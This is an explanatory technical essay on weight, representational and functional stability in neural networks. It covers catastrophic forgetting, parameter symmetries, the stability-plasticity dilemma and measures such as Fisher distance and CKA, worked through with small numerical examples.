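# Stability of weights, representations and behaviour in learning systems

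## Three things that can stay the same while a system learns

A learning system must change to learn, but it is useful only if some things about it stay the same. A child who picks up a second language should still speak the first. A language model trained further on computer code should still answer questions about history and refuse to help with a crime. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers call this stability, but the word covers three properties. The strengths of the connections inside the system may stay the same, or the internal activity that a given input produces, or only what the system does. One of these can change while another stays the same more often than one would expect, so evidence about one can be weak evidence about another.

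The distinction is easiest to see in artificial neural networks, where a researcher can inspect every part. A network is a chain of arithmetic steps that multiply incoming numbers by adjustable coefficients, called weights, and pass on the results. An input, such as an image or the words of a prompt, first produces a pattern of numbers in the intermediate units (the hidden activity, or representation) and then an output, such as a probability for each possible label or next word. Training adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to a target. Below, θ stands for all the weights, h(x; θ) for the hidden activity that input x produces at a chosen layer, and f(x; θ) for the output.

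### Learning one thing after another

A sequential learner trains on one task or body of data after another. In van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi's *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), the network can freely use data from the current step but no earlier data except what is stored in a memory buffer. The obvious way around this restriction is to retrain the network from scratch on all the data, old and new. Companies tend to do this, although it takes a great deal of computation.

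Training a network on one task and then another can erase what it learned from the first. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment with which McCloskey and Cohen brought the problem to attention in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that include a two. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn conflicting material forget too, but gradually, which is why McCloskey and Cohen called the network's forgetting catastrophic. The network forgets because it stores everything it has learned in a single shared set of weights, which is also what lets it generalise. Training on the twos moves those weights toward values that suit the twos, and nothing in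 the training objective keeps them near the values that suited the ones. Hinton and colleagues wrongly guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, the same network can learn both tasks if the trainer interleaves the examples, so a lack of capacity doesn't generally explain the forgetting.

The same problem occurs in larger, more recent networks. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a two-million-parameter transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on addition, digit reversal, digit sorting and addition modulo 1000, in that order. Each new task wiped out its accuracy on the earlier ones. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports experiments in which models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters also forget during continued training.

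Preventing forgetting can make it harder to learn. Carpenter and Grossberg (1993), in *Normal and Amnesic Learning, Recognition, and Memory by a Neural Model*, call this the stability-plasticity dilemma. A recognition system must learn quickly about significant new events without losing its memories to a flood of irrelevant or repetitive ones. Their example is learning new faces without risking forgetting one's parents' faces. Researchers now use the term more broadly for the trade-off between reducing forgetting and keeping a network able to learn anything new.

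Marek and colleagues found that the trade-off between stability and plasticity was stricter for some models than for others. They took small models trained mainly on English and trained them further on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text they had generated themselves. A model with plenty of spare capacity improved its Spanish without losing English, but one that had already seen 17,000 words or word-pieces per parameter could gain Spanish only by losing English. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) argue that the trade-off need not apply to a network as a whole, because many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. They address which solutions exist but not how a learner would reach one, and a learner without its old data may well not. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues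 (2026) hypothesise that even a sequential learner with perfect stability and plasticity would generalise less well than one trained on all the data together.

Some of the disagreement about the dilemma comes from leaving open what has to be stable.

### Three definitions

Let θ be the weights before some further training and θ′ the weights after it. Parametric stability means that the weights move little:

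‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖·‖ is a distance that may count some weights more than others, and ε is the largest acceptable movement.

Representational stability means that the same inputs keep evoking the same internal activity:

‖h(x; θ′) − h(x; θ)‖ ≤ ε for every input x in a chosen set S

This is the strict, unit-by-unit version. A looser version requires only that the relational geometry stay the same, meaning that inputs that evoked similar activity before still do, whichever units now carry it. Braun and colleagues record that geometry as a table of products, h(x)·h(z), one for each pair of inputs x and z. If the table stays the same, so does the geometry, even if every unit responds differently.

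Functional stability means that the same inputs keep producing the same outputs:

D(f(x; θ), f(x; θ′)) ≤ ε for every input x in S

where D is some measure of the difference between two outputs. For Marek and colleagues, forgetting simply is a failure of this kind, a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. (The "algorithmic stability" of learning theory is a different idea: how much a trained model would change if one training example were removed or replaced.)

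### A network with two weights

The smallest network in which weights, representations and behaviour are distinct has one input, one hidden unit and one output. For an input x, the hidden value is w₁·x and the output is w₂·w₁·x. Before the weights change, (w₁, w₂) = (2, 3), so the hidden value is 2x and the output is 6x.

| (w₁, w₂) | Hidden value | Output | What is left of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
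| (2, 3) | 2x | 6x | everything |
| (6, 1) | 6x | 6x | the output |
| (2, 5) | 2x | 10x | the hidden activity |
| (−2, −3) | −2x | 6x | the output and the relational geometry |
| (−2, 3) | −2x | −6x | the relational geometry |

Moving from (2, 3) to (6, 1) changes both weights and triples the hidden value, but the network's output stays the same for every input because the first weight is multiplied by three and the second is divided by three. In networks with many units, whole families of weight settings are interchangeable in this way.

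The table also shows which kinds of stability imply others. If a network's weights do not change, its representations and behaviour do not change either, provided that its architecture and any other statistics it stores also stay the same. (Some networks keep running averages of past activity and use them to rescale new activity.) A language model that samples its words at random may still write a different sentence each time in response to the same prompt, but it draws them from the same probabilities.

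Weights that change only slightly give a weaker guarantee of stable behaviour than weights that don't change at all. The pair (200, 0.03) also computes 6x, but adding 0.1 to its second weight changes the output to 26x, whereas the same addition in the original network changes it only to 6.2x. French uses the term "weight cliffs" for places where a small change in the weights destroys earlier learning. The size of a weight change therefore means little unless we know how sensitive the output is to that particular change.

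Fixed activity fixes behaviour only if the readout, which turns the activity into an output, is also fixed. In the third row, the hidden unit behaves exactly as before, but the output has changed from 6x to 10x. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, make a related point about larger networks: if two models differ in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. The looser kind of representational stability does not fix behaviour even when the readout is fixed. In the last row, the products h(x)·h(z) are all unchanged and the readout weight is still 3, but the sign of every output has flipped. This can happen because the readout responds to the activity of particular units, which can change while the relations among inputs stay the same.

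A system's behaviour can stay the same while its weights and activity change, in trained networks as well as in contrived arithmetic. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks in sequence while mixing in stored examples of the earlier ones. Accuracy stayed at or above 0.95 on almost every task at almost every checkpoint, but the correlation between early and late activity in response to the same test inputs fell to 0.59. In animals, neuroscientists call such gradual change representational drift. Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, reserve the term for cumulative change in activity without a change in performance. If performance changes too, they call it learning or forgetting.

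### The same on which inputs, and how nearly the same?

Functional stability always depends on two qualifications that researchers often leave unstated. One is the set of inputs S used to test it. If the toy network has a second input, so that its output is 6x + bz, but is tested only where z is zero, b can take any value without affecting the results. Large networks have many such untested directions. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree on a test set merely because its items are easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences that did not appear on the test set.

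The other qualification is how much difference is tolerated. A strict standard requires the same probabilities. A looser one requires only the same label, the option with the highest probability, so a model choosing between two answers still counts as unchanged if its confidence in one falls from 90% to 51%. An even looser standard requires only the same accuracy, which allows individual answers to change as long as the gains and losses balance. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found this balancing in compressed language models, copies that use less memory than the original. Accuracy barely changed, but similar numbers of answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. They call these changes flips, and recommend reporting the share of flips along with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

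Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same test. In 145 of them the two accuracies were identical, but in the median case of these, about 7.2% of the items had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 right answers had turned wrong and 34 wrong answers had turned right. These counts exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. Compression is not further training, so the figures can't be used to estimate how much a sequential learner changes. But gains and losses can cancel out whenever someone compares two versions of a model by their scores, so a matching score is a poor reason to think they behave alike.

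The scoring procedure also matters. Singh rescored one unchanged model on a set of mathematics problems, using a different rule for extracting the final answer from its text. Accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566, although every token of the model's output was the same.

### Knowledge and dispositions

A sequential learner should retain both knowledge and behavioural dispositions. Knowledge, such as the sums in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, is comparatively easy to check, because a tester can list the questions and mark the answers before and after further training. S is then the list of questions. A behavioural disposition, such as refusing harmful requests or admitting uncertainty, is a tendency to respond in a certain way across an open-ended range of situations. Nobody can list every harmful request, in every wording and language and at every point in a long conversation, so a tester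 can only sample S and generalise from the sample to the rest.

Stable behaviour on a sample of tests is weaker evidence of stable behaviour overall than it looks. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), behavioural evaluations cover only a small fraction of the settings that a deployed model may meet, and the gap is widest for long interactions that involve tools or several parties. More fundamentally, *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that outputs under sampled conditions do not single out the disposition that produced them. A model may refuse every harmful request on a test because it responds to the harm, or because it responds to certain words that happen to occur in all of them. Further training could change which of these is true without changing the test score. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends sampling behaviour across systematically varied conditions,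 such as uncertainty or social pressure, because accuracy under one fixed condition mainly measures what a model can do.

Knowledge and disposition can also change separately. A model may keep all its knowledge of chemistry but lose its reluctance to help with a poison, and a chemistry exam would not detect the loss. Asking the model about itself may not reveal it either. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) cautions that the dispositions a model claims on a questionnaire may not carry over to its actions. In the experiments of *Strangers to Themselves*, a model's statements about itself after tuning partly described the model as it was before tuning.

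## Why one behaviour permits many weights and many representations

The two-weight network computes 6x with the weights (2, 3), (6, 1), or any other pair whose product is 6. In larger networks, the weights can also vary in several other ways without changing the output. Researchers call a change of weights a symmetry if it preserves the output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) distinguishes the strictest symmetries, which preserve the output for every input, from looser ones, which preserve it only on some of the data or preserve only the training loss.

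### Changes that leave the output alone

The standard examples use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which add up their weighted inputs and pass on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A unit with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 contributes 3·max(0, 2x) to the output, which is 6x when x is positive. The last column of the table gives the sum, over hidden units, of each unit's activity for x = 1 times its activity for x = 2. This sum is one entry of the similarity matrix, which records relational geometry as such sums for pairs of inputs.

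| Change | Hidden units | Outgoing weights | h(1)·h(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | max(0, 2x) | 3 | 8 |
| Rescale by 3 | max(0, 6x) | 1 | 72 |
| Duplicate | max(0, 2x), twice | 1.5 and 1.5 | 16 |
| Add a unit with no outgoing weight | max(0, 2x) and max(0, 5x − 1) | 3 and 0 | 44 |
| Alter the weight on an unused input z | max(0, 2x + 7z) | 3 | 8, while z = 0 |

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive α and dividing its outgoing weight by α leaves the output unchanged, because max(0, αz) equals α·max(0, z). A negative α would activate the unit on inputs where it was previously off. An added unit with an outgoing weight of zero can respond to its inputs in any way without affecting the output.

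Permutation, which swaps two units along with all their connections, is missing from the table because it needs at least two units. It doesn't change the similarity matrix, since a sum over units doesn't depend on their order. But someone who recorded unit 5 before and after it was swapped would see its responses change to those of the other unit.

Unlike the others, the change in the bottom row preserves the output only on data in which z is always zero, for example when z is an edge pixel that is black in every training image.

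*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes that a quantity that changes under an exact symmetry is a property of the chosen weights and not of the function they compute. The straight-line distance the weights have moved is one such quantity. Moving them from (2, 3) to (6, 1) covers a distance of about 4.5 but leaves the network's function unchanged.

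### Every solution of a two-layer linear network

Nobody has fully described the solutions for ReLU networks in general, even with two layers. Braun and colleagues therefore removed the ReLUs. In a two-layer linear network, the hidden activity is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but it would have no hidden layer and so no representation to study.

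Suppose training minimises the mean squared error. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as the input or the output layer, whichever is smaller, then the best possible solutions are exactly the pairs of matrices that satisfy

W₂·W₁·Σxx = Σyx

Here Σxx is the average over the training examples of each input multiplied by each input, and Σyx is the average of each target multiplied by each input. The condition means that the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the inputs, so no change to the overall map W₂W₁ could reduce them. With one training example, where x = 1 and the target is 6, the condition becomes w₂·w₁ = 6, and its solutions form a hyperbola. With more weights, the solutions form a surface of many dimensions called the solution manifold.

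For any invertible matrix Q with as many rows and columns as there are hidden units, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. The hidden activity does change, since Q can rotate it, stretch it or mix it across units. In the two-weight network, where Q is a single number, Q = 3 turns (2, 3) into (6, 1) and Q = −1 turns it into (−2, −3). A ReLU layer allows far fewer choices of Q, because it sets negative values to zero unit by unit, and mixing the units before this step generally gives a different result from mixing them afterwards.

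Q alone doesn't produce every solution, because networks can also differ in how they treat inputs that the task doesn't need. The hidden layer can carry input directions that vary in the training data but don't affect the targets, provided the readout cancels them. For example, let n be such an input, and let the two hidden units be 2x + n and n. With readout weights 3 and −3, the output is 3(2x + n) − 3n = 6x, so n affects both hidden units but not the output. Other input directions never occur in the training data, so the first-layer weights on them can take any value.

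Braun and colleagues single out four classes of solution, according to what else the weights minimise besides the training error.

| Class | What it also minimises | Hidden activity on the training inputs | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost arbitrary | free |
| Least-squares | the overall map W₂W₁ | almost arbitrary | free |
| Minimum representation-norm | hidden activity and readout weights | fixed up to rotation or reflection | unique |
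| Minimum weight-norm | both weight matrices | fixed up to rotation or reflection | unique |

In each case, the quantity minimised is a sum of squares. Every minimum weight-norm solution is a least-squares solution, and every least-squares solution is a general solution. Every minimum representation-norm solution is also a general solution, but it need not be a least-squares solution, because it may still respond to input directions absent from the training data. The two minimum-norm classes are the same when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

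Otherwise, the minimum weight-norm and minimum representation-norm solutions can differ, even with two weights. Suppose the only training example is x = 2 with a target of 12, so w₁w₂ must still be 6. The minimum weight-norm solution is (√6, √6), as for x = 1. But each unit of w₁ now produces twice as much hidden activity, so the minimum representation-norm solution is (√3, 2√3), which has a smaller first weight.

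In both minimum-norm classes, the training data determine the similarity matrix completely. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific, and call a representation task-agnostic if its similarity matrix depends on which solution the network has. They illustrate the difference with a network that learns the properties of 16 items arranged in a hierarchy (a pea is alive, is a plant, is not a bird). In the minimum representation-norm solution, items that are close in the hierarchy evoke similar activity. The minimum weight-norm solution mixes that hierarchy with the accidental similarities among the input vectors. For the general class, they chose a solution that performs the task equally well, but in which the hidden activity for the 16 items, laid out as a grid, forms a picture of an elephant.

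### A random walk and two elephants

Braun and colleagues tested how this freedom affects what an observer of the hidden layer would see by letting networks drift along the solution manifold for 100 steps. The task had six inputs, two outputs and four randomly generated training examples, and the network had 16 hidden units. For the least-squares class, each step added random noise to both weight matrices, then returned the network to a solution by gradient descent on the same task, with a correction to keep it within the class. The output on the training examples was therefore the same at every recorded step.

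A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden activity and then left unchanged soon failed, but the network's own readout kept working because W₂ changed along with W₁. A fixed similarity matrix would not have prevented this failure, because the activity in the minimum-norm classes can still rotate or, as in the two-weight network, flip its sign.

The walk shows that a decoder can fail while behaviour stays perfectly stable. Because the walk is a construction, it can't show that networks or brains drift this way on their own.

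Braun and colleagues then used a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. They adjusted its weights until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images, displayed as a grid, looked like a picture of two elephants. They constrained the optimisation to keep the predicted digit the same for every image in the training set.

This functional stability is weaker than in the linear case. The constraint covered only the labels of the training images, not the probabilities, so the reshaped network may well be less confident or behave differently on new digits. Braun and colleagues avoided this weakness in a separate manipulation that used only exact symmetries of the kind in the first table. It gave the same trained network a task-agnostic similarity matrix while keeping its output identical.

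In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study exact symmetries in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They consider many symmetries, including those involving groups of units whose contributions cancel one another, and prove that all of them affect the hidden activity by adding, duplicating or scaling features, or by undoing one of these changes. A feature here is one unit's pattern of activity across the inputs. For ReLU networks, the similarity matrix then splits into an essential part, from features that the function needs, and an auxiliary part, from features whose contributions to the output cancel or are zero.

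Theiss and colleagues' worked example is XOR, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent found six two-unit ReLU networks that solve it. These fall into two families that compute different functions away from the four XOR inputs, and the similarity matrices of the two families are almost uncorrelated. The researchers then took a network from one family and added a unit copied from the other family, with an outgoing weight of zero. By duplicating this unit and scaling up its activity, they brought the network's similarity matrix close to that of the other family without changing the function the network computed.

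Adding hidden units allows more such manipulation, up to a limit that doesn't depend on what the network computes. If the test inputs outnumber the input dimensions by at most one, as is common with images, the similarity matrix's correlation with any reference matrix can generally be brought arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For ten test inputs, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough.

Theiss and colleagues argue that this freedom isn't limited to easy tasks, because extra units restore it however complex the function is, and in practice networks grow along with their tasks. They are responding to a view they call contravariance, which holds that harder tasks admit fewer solutions. That would explain why large networks trained on broad data often end up with similar representations. But if large networks do converge despite their extra units, the difficulty of the task can't be the whole explanation,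 and something about which solutions training reaches must contribute. If anything, the result understates the freedom, since they don't claim that their symmetries cover every network with the same function.

### Why noise in the weights narrows the choice

Trained networks often do have representations that reflect the task. Braun and colleagues tested three advantages that could favour such representations: low error on new data, robustness to noise in the inputs, and robustness to noise in the weights. Only robustness to noise in the weights selects task-specific representations.

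The other two fail because they depend only on the overall map W₂W₁. Two networks with the same map produce the same outputs, so they have the same error on any new dataset. Noise in the inputs passes through the same map and on average adds an error proportional to the sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁. This favours the least-squares solutions but leaves their similarity matrix unconstrained.

Noise in the weights acts on each layer separately. Take the two-weight network with x = 1, and add independent errors e₁ and e₂ to its weights. The output becomes (w₂ + e₂)(w₁ + e₁), which misses w₂w₁ by

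w₂·e₁ + w₁·e₂ + e₁·e₂

The readout weight w₂ multiplies the error in the first weight, and the hidden activity, which equals w₁ here, multiplies the error in the readout weight. If both errors have mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the cross terms average to zero and the expected squared error is 0.01·(w₁² + w₂²) + 0.0001.

| (w₁, w₂) | w₁² + w₂² | Expected squared error, noise on each weight | Expected squared error, noise on the input |
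|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 13 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| (6, 1) | 37 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| (0.5, 12) | 144.25 | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| (√6, √6) | 12 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Input noise of the same size gives an error of 36 × 0.01 = 0.36 in every row, because every row computes 6x. The errors from weight noise differ by a factor of twelve across the rows. The balanced point (√6, √6) gives the smallest possible error from weight noise, since w₁² + w₂² equals (w₁ − w₂)² + 2w₁w₂, and 2w₁w₂ is always 12. The point (−√6, −√6) is equally good. Minimising the error from weight noise therefore fixes the square of the hidden activity but not its sign, and a similarity matrix with a single hidden unit contains only the square.

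In larger networks the same pressure removes irrelevant activity. The network that carried n through its hidden layer needed readout weights of 3 and −3, whose squares add up to 18, compared with 9 for a single weight of 3. Its hidden activity was also larger. Both differences make it more sensitive to weight noise, with no benefit. Braun and colleagues prove that the expected training error under weight noise depends on the sum of the squared hidden activities plus the sum of the squared readout weights, so only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise it. The proof scales the noise in each layer in a convenient way, but other scalings change the result only by constant factors.

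The argument was tested on eight MNIST networks by applying four exact or data-dependent symmetries to each. With almost no noise, none of the altered networks had a higher test error than the originals. Weight noise hurt the networks with rescaled, added or duplicated units more than the originals, though the effect was smaller for duplicated units because independent errors in the copies partly average out. Input noise hurt only the networks with altered weights on unused input directions, as expected, because noise puts values into pixels that had always been blank.

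A network will not necessarily reach the robust solutions. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) analyses two-layer linear networks using the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, which measures how unevenly the weights are spread between the layers. Gradient descent in very small steps never changes this difference. A two-weight network that starts with positive weights and w₂² − w₁² = 5 will therefore learn 6x at (2, 3), and it can't move from there to (√6, √6), even though that point is more robust. To reach the balanced point, the network must start balanced or be trained with something that pushes its weights towards smaller values, such as a penalty on large weights. Braun and colleagues accordingly describe the preference for task-specific representations as a bias of some training procedures, not as a general law.

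### Equivalent solutions and the stability-plasticity dilemma

Braun and colleagues' claim that the stability-plasticity dilemma "need not apply at the network level" depends on there being many equivalent solutions. They criticise methods that preserve old knowledge by restraining individual connections, such as elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. They are right that a connection can change without the network losing a memory.

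The dilemma, however, is about learning something new, which requires a network to change its output on some inputs while keeping it on the old ones. Moving among solutions that agree on every input does not do this. Braun and colleagues' derivation for a second dataset shows that if a linear network must remain an optimal solution for the first dataset, its overall map can change only in input directions that the first dataset never used. A new task that uses the same directions but requires different answers therefore has no solution on the old manifold, just as no choice of two weights computes both 6x and 10x.

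Training on the new task may not lead to weights that solve both tasks, even when such weights exist. Adding a second input z with its own first-layer weight v to the two-weight network makes its output w₂·(w₁x + vz). Training on the old task, in which z was always zero, left the network at w₁ = 2, v = 0 and w₂ = 3. The new task has one example, x = 1 and z = 1, with a target of 10. Raising only v, to 4/3, would solve the new task without changing the old answers. But gradient descent on the new example alone changes all three weights, since all three affect the error, and in small steps it ends near w₁ = 2.48, v = 0.48 and w₂ = 3.37. For the old input x = 1 and z = 0, the network now outputs about 8.4 instead of 6.

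The network in the random walk kept its function through large changes, but gradient descent on the original training examples repaired the damage after each disturbance. A sequential learner doesn't have those examples, so the random walk doesn't show that such a learner could change as much and keep its function.

There is also direct evidence against the strong reading of the claim, some of it from the same researchers. Dominé and colleagues, including Braun and Saxe, derived the exact course of learning for two-layer linear networks learning one task after another. They found that later tasks can overwrite earlier ones whatever the balance between the layers.

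The balance can nevertheless affect later learning. Dominé and colleagues found that shifting it towards larger readout weights after the initial training made networks fine-tune faster and perform better on new data. The balance can also affect forgetting, as the example with z shows. If the network instead starts at w₁ = 6 and w₂ = 1, with v still zero, the same new example raises the old answer from 6 to about 9.8. If it starts at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 12, the answer rises only to about 8.0. All these networks gave identical answers before the new training, even for inputs with z present. The one that forgot least was also by far the most fragile under random weight noise. At least here, then, robustness to random changes is a poor guide to how much a network will forget when training changes its weights in a particular direction.

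## How each kind of stability is measured

Researchers measure stability by comparing two checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in its training. They can compare the weights, or run the same inputs through both copies and compare the internal activity or the outputs. Every measure reduces the comparison to a number and discards the rest, so two sound measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of checkpoints.

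### Distance between weights

The simplest measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes in all the weights:

‖θ′ − θ‖ = √Σᵢ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)²

A direct comparison of weights treats every weight alike, however much the output depends on it. It can also show a difference between networks that compute the same function. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) points out that this can happen when the filters in an image network are reordered.

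*Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) compares the distance a network's weights move during training with the average change in its outputs. The network was an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. A given movement of the weights changed the outputs more early in training than late. For most of training, the weights tended to move further between one pass through the data and the next when the outputs changed less. Networks with different random starting weights began with weights that were far apart and moved further apart, but at first they computed nearly the same function and changed it in nearly the same way.

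A better measure counts each weight change according to its effect on the output. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, start from the average difference between two networks' outputs over a set of inputs. If KL divergence measures that difference, then for small weight changes it is approximately

½ (θ′ − θ)ᵀ F (θ′ − θ)

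where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the output probabilities are to each weight and each pair of weights. A large network has far too many pairs to store, so elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal of F, with one sensitivity Fᵢ per weight:

½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)²

The two-weight network illustrates how the full and diagonal formulas differ. If x = 1 and the output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared change in the output. At weights (2, 3), the output's derivative is 3 with respect to the first weight and 2 with respect to the second. For weight changes Δ₁ and Δ₂, the full formula therefore gives ½(3Δ₁ + 2Δ₂)² and the diagonal one gives ½(9Δ₁² + 4Δ₂²).

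| Move | Euclidean distance | Diagonal Fisher | Full Fisher | Actual KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) to (2, 3.1) | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (200, 0.03) to (200, 0.13) | 0.1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| (2, 3) to (2.2, 2.73), rescaling by 1.1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.0015 | 0 |
| (2, 3) to (6, 1), rescaling by 3 | 4.5 | 80 | 32 | 0 |

Fisher weighting distinguishes the harmless step of 0.1 from the disastrous one. In the small rescaling, the effects of the two weight changes cancel, but the diagonal version omits this cancellation because it treats each weight separately. In the large rescaling, even the full matrix is badly wrong because it describes the sensitivities at the starting point, and they change along the way. Dhawan and colleagues found a similar problem in real sequential learning, where the exact second-order formula sometimes protected old tasks poorly. They also warn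 that many implementations estimate F from gradients on the training labels instead of labels drawn from the model's predictions, and that this shortcut can behave differently.

### Comparing hidden activity

Unit-by-unit measures take one input at a time. If h and h′ are the activity vectors that an input evokes at the two checkpoints, their cosine similarity is

cos(h, h′) = h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The cosine similarity between two activity vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Unlike Euclidean distance, it ignores the overall strength of the activity. Correlation first subtracts each vector's mean across units, so it also ignores a constant added to every unit's activity. Researchers usually average the result over many inputs.

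The result also depends on what goes into the vector. In Si and Qin's recurrent network, the correlation between checkpoints 17 tasks apart was about 0.63 for the units' average activity over a trial, but about 0.43 for each unit's time course. In their image network, they avoided the usual normalisation step, which stores running averages, because shifts in those averages could have been mistaken for drift.

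Measures of relational geometry compare similarity matrices. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Let H hold the activity, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's mean. The similarity matrix is then K = HHᵀ, and

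CKA = Σ K·K′ / √(Σ K² · Σ K′²)

where each sum runs over all entries of the matrices. This is the cosine between the two matrices, read as long lists of numbers. CKA is 1 if the relational geometry is the same apart from overall scale. It ignores rotations, reflections, reordering of units, uniform scaling and any constant shift.

Probes test whether a network's activity can still be used to make a particular distinction. A frozen probe is trained on the old activity and applied unchanged to the new activity. A refitted probe is trained again on the new activity, using the old task's inputs and labels. Refitted probes can succeed on tasks that the network itself now fails. They need to be tested on inputs not used in training, because a linear classifier that reads at least as many units as it has training inputs can usually fit any labels.

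### A rotation, a shift and a merger

Suppose a layer has two units, and inputs from two classes produce the activity (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The readout assigns an input to one class if the first coordinate is positive and to the other if it is negative. The table shows three ways further training might change the activity.

| Change | New activity | Cosine with old activity | Distance moved | Frozen readout | Refitted readout |
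|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90 degrees | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 0 | 1.41 | chance | perfect |
| Shift by (0, 2) | (1, 2) and (−1, 2) | 0.45 | 2 | perfect | perfect |
| Merge | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | chance | chance |

After the rotation, every activity vector is at right angles to its original direction, but the relational geometry is unchanged. The dot product of each vector with itself is still 1, and the dot product of the two vectors is still −1. The frozen readout receives zero for both classes, so it performs at chance, while a refitted readout uses the second coordinate and makes no errors.

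The shift moves the points further than the rotation does, and the cosine falls to 1/√5, or about 0.45. The frozen readout still works because the movement lies entirely in its null space, the directions that don't affect its output. The raw products change from 1 and −1 to 5 and 3, but subtracting each unit's mean removes the shift, so the centred similarity matrix does not change.

The merger has the same effect as the rotation on the cosine, the distance and the frozen readout. But it destroys the distinction between the classes, whereas the rotation only moves it. The similarity matrix reveals the difference, as does a refitted readout. (CKA needs more than two inputs to be useful, since with two it is 1 whenever their activities differ at all.)

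In a whole network, a rotation harms behaviour only if the later layers do not adjust to it. In the random walk that Braun and colleagues constructed, the later layers adjusted, and only the frozen probe failed.

### What a similarity score should ignore

CKA counts uneven stretching as change. Suppose two units respond to four inputs with activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the first unit's activity then triples. CKA falls from 1 to 0.78, even though the next layer could undo the change by dividing its weights on the first unit by three. Some researchers therefore want a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation, an argument that Klabunde and colleagues trace to Raghu and colleagues. Canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical method, has this property.

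Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this tolerance gives every representation the same score if the layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs and no input's activity is a weighted sum of the others'. Under these conditions, a linear map can turn any arrangement of the inputs into any other. They also argue that stretching a representation affects how the network learns, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activity varies most. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a standard operation in image networks, applies an invertible linear transformation that changes a network's behaviour.

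Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained from different random starts and found that CKA matched each layer with its counterpart, which earlier measures failed to do. This is good evidence that CKA can recognise corresponding layers, but not that it is the best measure for every purpose. Klabunde and colleagues collected the published comparisons of such measures and found that none was best overall.

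CKA can also stay high when a representation has lost all information about the class, because the directions with the most variation dominate the score. For example, four inputs might produce the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) in two units, with the sign of the second unit determining the class. If training sets the second unit to zero for every input, no probe of any kind can recover the class, but CKA between the original and new activations is still 0.99995.

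### Mapping new features back onto old ones

Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, wanted a measure that would stand in for a refitted probe but be easier to analyse mathematically. Their representation discrepancy asks how well a linear map T can turn the new checkpoint's features back into the old ones:

D = min over T of [ max over x of ‖h(x; θ) − T·h(x; θ′)‖ ]

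Here x ranges over the inputs of one earlier task, so D is the error on the worst input under the best map. If D is close to zero, any linear probe C that worked on the old features has a counterpart CT that works about as well on the new ones. In the two-unit example, D is 0 for the rotation and the shift, and 1 for the merger. A large D doesn't prove that the network has lost the ability to do the task, since the missing features may never have been necessary for it.

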